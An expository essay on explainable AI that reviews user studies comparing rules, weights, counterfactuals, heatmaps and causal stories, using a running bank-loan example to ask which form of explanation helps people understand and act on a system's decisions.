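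## Which form of machine explanation helps users most

Before the bank writes to Mara, it could send different customers different forms of explanation and test how well each group understands its system. Several researchers have run tests like this to compare if-then rules with weight explanations, which list how much each input counted for or against a decision. A weight explanation of the bank's system might look like this:

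- Add 2 points for each percentage point of debt relative to income.
- Subtract 5 points for each year as a customer.
- Subtract 30 points if someone guarantees the loan.
- Subtract 65 points for everyone.

The bank refuses anyone whose total is above zero. Mara's debts are 50 per cent of her income and she has been a customer for three years, so her total is 100 − 15 − 65 = 20 and she doesn't get the loan. Her sister's total is 90 − 10 − 30 − 65 = −15, so she gets the loan. Mara can work out from the weights how far over the limit she is, but she has to do some arithmetic.

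### Earlier tests of rules and weights

The debate over whether rules or weights work better is older than AI. In the 1970s, researchers studying human judgement found that adding up a few cues, even with equal weights, worked well compared with people's informal rules. Later research found that short, explicit rules could do about as well as regression, a statistical method for calculating weights, when time or information was limited.

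Early tests of machine explanations also conflicted, according to a summary in *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026). Ribeiro and colleagues found that people predicted a system's decisions more precisely and with less effort when they had anchors. A broader study found an advantage for LIME, a method that estimates weights for one decision at a time. Slack and colleagues (2019) reported that people could follow decision trees more easily than weights in individual cases. In counterfactual tasks, one study found that no form was clearly better, while Arora and colleagues (2022) found some benefit from weights when people edited texts. These studies used different tasks and data, so any of their results could be due to something other than the form of explanation.

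### Wine and mushrooms

Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested both forms on the same data. They trained one small neural network to sort wines by quality and another to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous, using no more than six attributes for each. They labelled the answers "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about wine or mushrooms. Then they approximated each network, once with a decision tree and once with a set of weights.

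The 340 participants saw the tree, the weights, or a random mixture of the two. Each person predicted 40 decisions and then tried 40 times to reverse a decision by changing one attribute, which makes more than 27,000 trials in all. In some trials the explanation was in view, and in others people had to rely on memory. After every prediction, they learned what the network had decided. The average accuracy of their predictions was:

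| Form and subject | Explanation in view | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Rules, wine | 74.8% | 63.9% |
| Weights, mushrooms | 65.6% | Not significantly different |
| Weights, wine | Not significantly different | 72.3% |

People predicted a machine's decisions about mushrooms much better from rules than from weights when they could see the explanation. People who had to predict decisions about wine from memory did better if they had learned weights rather than rules. Larger trees and longer lists of weights made no significant difference.

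Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that rules are harder to remember than to read, while people absorb weights more easily. But hiding the weights would also make no difference if people weren't using them. Everyone received feedback, so they could have learned something about the networks without any explanation, and the study had no group without explanations to measure how much. It is quite plausible that people ignored the weights for mushrooms, since those who could see the weights did barely better than those trying to remember the rules. It is less plausible for wine, where both groups had the same feedback but those who had seen weights did better from memory. They probably learned something from the weights, unless half-remembered rules made the other group do worse.

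The percentages don't measure how well the bank's customers would do, because another 300 people, almost half of those who tried to take part, were excluded for failing the screening questions about the display and the explanations. Even the people who remained scored well below the 90 per cent they would have got by following either explanation perfectly.

### How people reasoned

Before the main experiment, 24 students thought aloud as they used both forms. Bin Rawshan and colleagues identified seven strategies, which Mara could apply to her loan as follows:

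| Task | Form | Strategy | How Mara might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Weights | Approximate calculation | "About 100, minus 15, minus 65, is above zero, so they'll refuse me." |
| Predict | Weights | Feature attribution | "My debts are high and I'm a new customer, so they'll refuse me." |
| Predict | Rules | Following the tree | "Over 40 per cent, then under ten years, so they'll refuse me." |
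| Reverse | Weights | Inverse calculation | "I'm 20 points over, at 2 points each, so my debts must fall by 10 percentage points." |
| Reverse | Weights | Inverse feature attribution | "Debts matter most, so I'll pay off a good part of them." |
| Reverse | Rules | Crossing a threshold | "The limit is 40 per cent, so I'll get my debts down to that." |
| Reverse | Either | Availability heuristic | "Paying off debts worked last time, so I'll do it again." |

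Each strategy has a weakness. One student could remember only the first weight. Another followed the tree from memory but compared a wine with a cut-off of 0.56 instead of 0.72. The availability heuristic is quick, but a change that reversed one decision may not affect the next.

### A model of the user's memory

To explain the results, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a program that imitates a person reading, remembering and using an explanation. It stores each weight as one item in memory. For a tree, it stores the attribute tested at each branching point, the cut-off, and where each branch leads, all as separate items. Whether it can recall an item depends on the item's activation:

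activation = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …) − mismatches + noise

Each t is the time since one of the occasions when the program used the item, and a mismatch is a difference between the item and what the program is trying to recall. The program recalls the item if its activation exceeds a threshold. For example, suppose we measure time in seconds and ignore mismatches and noise. An item used once, 40 seconds ago, has an activation of −1.84. If the program also used it 10 seconds ago, the activation rises to −0.75.

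This helps explain why trees are hard to use from memory. People must recall several items in the right order, and one failure can send them down the wrong branch or leave them stuck. If Mara has a 90 per cent chance of recalling each item and needs six, she will recall them all only 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). Forgetting a weight does less harm, because the other attributes often still point to the right answer. The feature attribution strategy doesn't need exact weights. The program starts with a rough estimate of which way each attribute pushes the decision and adjusts it after feedback.

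CoXAM also has to choose a strategy. It gives each one a value:

value = chance of being right − γ × seconds needed

Here γ is the penalty for each second of effort. In the simulated wine trials with the explanation in view, feature attribution was right 75.5 per cent of the time and took 11.2 seconds, while following the tree was right 72.1 per cent of the time and took 8.7 seconds. If γ is 0.02, feature attribution scores 0.755 − 0.224 = 0.531 and following the tree scores 0.721 − 0.174 = 0.547. The program would therefore follow the tree, although that is slightly less accurate. When it could use both forms, it did generally favour the rules.

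The best strategy depends on the data. In the wine simulations, feature attribution was right 73.3 per cent of the time and approximate calculation only 48.1 per cent, partly because the sums involved larger numbers. With mushrooms, approximate calculation did better, at 62.7 per cent against 52.8 per cent for feature attribution. The mushrooms' attributes were also less regularly related to the network's decisions, which suits a decision tree. Similarly, if the bank were wary of applicants under 21 and over 75 but not of those in between, a tree could test age twice, but a single weight for age could not express this pattern.

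The program's predictions closely matched people's accuracy across the 12 combinations of subject, form and viewing condition (a correlation of 0.91, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points). The match is less impressive because Bin Rawshan and colleagues had adjusted three numbers to fit each person's own answers. They also used the program to estimate how often people used each strategy, rather than asking the 340 participants how they reasoned. The account of memory is plausible, but predicting the results for a new subject before collecting them would be a stronger test.

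### Reversing a decision

People were much worse at reversing decisions than at predicting them. With wine, they succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time when given weights and 26.8 per cent when given rules. With mushrooms, success rates did not differ significantly between the forms.

Fidelity probably explains much of the advantage weights had in the wine result. When simulated users could see the tree and pushed a wine past one of its cut-offs, they reversed the tree's decision 61.3 per cent of the time but the network's only 33.2 per cent. When they relied on their rough sense of the weights, the two figures were closer, at 55.8 and 50.3 per cent. So the tree's cut-offs often didn't match the points where the network's decision changed.

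Bin Rawshan and colleagues had tried to make the comparison fair by choosing cases in which each explanation agreed with the network 90 per cent of the time, but that figure covered only the original cases. People who change a wine just enough to cross a cut-off create a new case near the boundary between decisions, where a small error in the cut-off matters most. Suppose the bank's real limit is 37 per cent of income instead of 40. The 40 per cent rule would still be right about most applicants, but Mara could pay off £3,000 and be refused again.

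### Judging other people's loans

Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, added counterfactual explanations to the comparison. They trained a system on a Dutch lender's records and asked 179 people to decide on four loan applications. The system's predictions were wrong for two of the four. People decided once after seeing the prediction and again after seeing an explanation, which was either LIME weights, an anchor or a counterfactual. All the groups saw the same system, but half were told it was 96 per cent accurate and half that it was 63 per cent accurate.

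| Accuracy people were told | Form | Correct before (out of 4) | Correct after (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Weights | 2.14 | 2.21 | 3.66 |
| 96% | Rule | 2.27 | 2.23 | 3.80 |
| 96% | Counterfactual | 1.70 | 1.85 | 3.41 |
| 63% | Weights | 2.13 | 2.45 | 3.39 |
| 63% | Rule | 2.39 | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| 63% | Counterfactual | 2.39 | 2.84 | 3.19 |

People found rules the most satisfying and easiest to understand, and counterfactuals the least satisfying. But only counterfactuals significantly improved their decisions, by an average of 0.31 of a decision. Chae and colleagues suggest that satisfaction and effectiveness may be unrelated. That would fit the experiments on the drink-drive system, where people's ratings also did not predict how much they learned.

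But the evidence that counterfactuals work best is weak. A participant who always agreed with the system would get two decisions right, and most groups did little better. Chae and colleagues tested whether each form improved decisions, but not whether counterfactuals improved them more than the other forms. Among people who thought the system was 96 per cent accurate, those shown counterfactuals still made the worst decisions afterwards.

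The significant result comes mainly from the last row of the table, and the published averages for that group are inconsistent. After the explanation, its members reportedly agreed with an average of 3.48 of the four predictions. Even if they agreed with both correct predictions, they must also have agreed with 1.48 of the wrong ones, so they made at most 2.52 correct decisions on average, but the reported figure is 2.84. Unless Chae and colleagues scored the decisions in some way they don't describe, at least one of these figures is wrong.

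The comparison also does not isolate form, because the methods can select different facts. An anchor might include an applicant's credit score while the counterfactual for the same applicant includes her income. Chae and colleagues noticed this problem when they planned the other half of the experiment. They had considered training one accurate and one inaccurate system, but the explanations then differed in content, so they used a single system and changed only the accuracy they announced. They had no similar way to keep the content the same across forms.

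### Explanations that are partly wrong

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the correctness of an explanation can affect understanding when its form stays the same. In the experiment, 200 people saw jagged curves that a simulated system sorted into two classes. The system put a curve in Class A if one short stretch of it contained an added peak, and in Class B if that stretch contained an added valley. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the explanation to know where to look.

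The explanation was a heatmap, a visual form of weight explanation that uses colour to show how much each part of an input mattered. For one group, the colour covered the correct part of the curve. For the others, Baer and colleagues moved it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it was in the right place. After 20 practice curves with feedback, people predicted the system's decisions on 20 more without feedback, then described the pattern they thought the system used.

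| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

With 70 per cent overlap, people did little better than guessing, and reducing the overlap further made no meaningful difference. The result for 85 per cent was inconclusive. Performance fell by almost 15 percentage points between full and 70 per cent overlap, slightly more than the gap between rules and weights in the mushroom experiment. The two experiments measure correctness differently, so we can't convert one figure into the other, but an effect this large is a good reason to distrust any comparison in which one form of explanation is more faithful to the system than the other.

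The descriptions show that people can predict a system's decisions without correctly describing its rule. With a fully correct heatmap, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, but only 12 described the right pattern. Nine described a wrong one, and two found no pattern or described only the heatmap. Some may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words, as Wilson and Keil would expect. Others may have learned to react to the shape under the colour without thinking about why it mattered.

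People were poor judges of their own understanding. Even with 55 per cent overlap, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the system worked, compared with 59 per cent of those who had correct heatmaps. Their ratings were related to their accuracy only when the heatmap was fully correct, and even then the relationship was weak to moderate. The bank's customers would be in an even worse position, because they don't get 20 practice decisions with the answers.

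### Direct text or a story

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran the best-matched comparison of two forms in September 2026. They gave 240 Chinese speakers causal graphs, in which arrows link causes to effects, together with one of two texts. One text stated each relationship directly in terms of variables. The other was a story about fictional characters who had goals and lived through the same sequence of causes and effects. Both texts contained the same causal facts and figures, and their lengths differed by less than 10 per cent.

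People answered six questions about the graphs, which covered private tutoring and interest rates. The questions tested whether people could spot a common cause behind a correlation, notice that someone had selected cases by their outcome, and avoid holding the wrong thing constant. For example, if tutoring affects students' sleep, which in turn affects their test scores, comparing only students who sleep equally long leaves out the part of tutoring's effect that comes through sleep.

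People who read the story answered 91.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 87.9 per cent for those who read the direct text. This difference was not significant in the main planned analysis (p = 0.57). A second analysis, which estimated the average effect across the whole group, found a small but significant advantage for the story (p = 0.04). The questions were too easy to show which form works better, since more than three-quarters of the participants got all six right.

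The story seemed to help most with the questions about total effects, where it raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the second analysis, perhaps because following events in order helps people remember that sleep comes between tutoring and scores. But there were only two such questions, and the advantage was not significant in the main type of analysis. The story also made people feel more present in the situation but didn't make the task feel easier.

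Deng and colleagues then watched 24 other people use a graph, a direct text and a story together, and interviewed them. All 24 relied on the graph or its figures for the basic structure. Twenty used the direct text for precise checks, such as whether an arrow meant an increase or a decrease, and 23 either used the story or saw some value in it. People mostly switched formats when they got stuck. One participant didn't understand why a rice plant's leaf area affected its risk of falling over until reading the story, but also complained that it contained unnecessary detail.

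People may not want to choose just one form of explanation. When interviewers asked about ideal explanations, most participants wanted a short one first, with more available on demand. Nobody has tested whether this would improve their answers. Both groups in the main experiment also had the graph, which limits how much either text could add. And because the two texts described the same causes, we can't tell from the experiment whether a causal story would help more than a rule.

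### Who wants which explanation

People's preferences also depend on the decision being explained. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025), 698 Americans each read about one AI decision, such as a medical diagnosis, a film recommendation or a refused loan, and ranked six explanations of it. Overall, they preferred the complete explanation, which listed all the causes. But those who read about the refused loan preferred a counterfactual and a comparison with a successful applicant.

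Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in lending and online advertising. People generally disliked counterfactuals, but less so after bad news such as a refused loan. Ramon and colleagues had predicted this because people tend to favour positive information. A counterfactual explanation of a refusal describes how the applicant could have got the loan, while one of an approval describes how she could have lost it.

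This may explain why counterfactuals were so unpopular in the loan study by Chae and colleagues. Its participants were judging other people's applications, so they had no use for advice on how to get a loan. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) describe a similar mismatch in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*. Engineers may provide a ranked list of influential variables and consider it transparent, while the people who have to act on it want to know what would happen if they changed something.

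Preferences also vary by person and by application. Of the people who commented on comparisons in the study by Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 14 disliked being compared with others, while 17 liked being compared with people who were typical or similar to them. Ramon and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of deliberate thinking more strongly preferred specific facts to general categories. Specific facts were also more popular for loans than for advertisements.

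The two studies differ in how well they isolate form. The six explanations that Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues tested varied in length and content, so people who ranked the complete one first may have wanted more information. Ramon and colleagues had people choose between explanations that combined different formats, numbers of facts (three or six) and levels of specificity, so researchers can estimate the appeal of each feature separately. But both studies measured only preferences, so they don't show whether a refused applicant would learn more from the counterfactual she prefers.

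### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair comparison would use two explanations that agree about every possible case, which is easy to arrange for a simple system. Suppose the bank refuses people only if their debts exceed 40 per cent of income, they have been customers for less than ten years, and nobody guarantees the loan. The bank could state this as a rule, or it could use weights, giving one point for each condition and refusing anyone with three points. Both versions name the same facts at about the same length and lead to the same decision for every applicant, including those who change something and apply again. If customers understood one version better, its form would be the likely reason.

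Many systems are harder to describe equally well in both forms. If the bank refused anyone who met at least two of the three conditions, the points version would only need its limit lowered, but the rule would need a line for each pair. If it refused everyone under 21 or over 75, the rule would take one line, but no single weight for age would work. Researchers then have to accept a difference in length or fidelity. So when the better form depends on the data, this may be because one form allows a shorter accurate description of that particular system.

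The facts in both versions should also be equally familiar to people. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) describes a method for building explanations from attributes that people find easy to understand. Users rated these explanations higher on average, but the difference was not significant, so familiarity may matter less than expected.

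Display can also vary with form. Bin Rawshan and colleagues drew their rules as a branching diagram and put their weights in a table with bars, so people may have been responding partly to the layout. The effects of display are hard to predict. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, showed 455 people heatmaps in different colours. People with visual impairments did about as well as everyone else but were less confident, and colours designed for accessibility sometimes widened the gap. A designer who used the accessible colours for only one of two forms could put that form at a disadvantage.

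A test also needs a task on which an explanation could help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which an AI system helped people judge texts, and found that the tasks differed greatly in how much an explanation could add to what people managed alone. In one of the tasks, detecting deceptive texts, one group saw heatmaps that highlighted words at random. Including such a group shows whether people benefit from what an explanation contains or merely from having one.

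The bank could run such a test on its own customers by randomly giving each one the rule, the points version, a useless explanation or none. It would then ask them to predict decisions about new applicants and name changes that would reverse a refusal, and check their answers against its real system. It should test them with the explanation in view and again a few weeks later without it, because a loan officer can always check the rules on her screen, but Mara may have lost the letter by the time she applies again.
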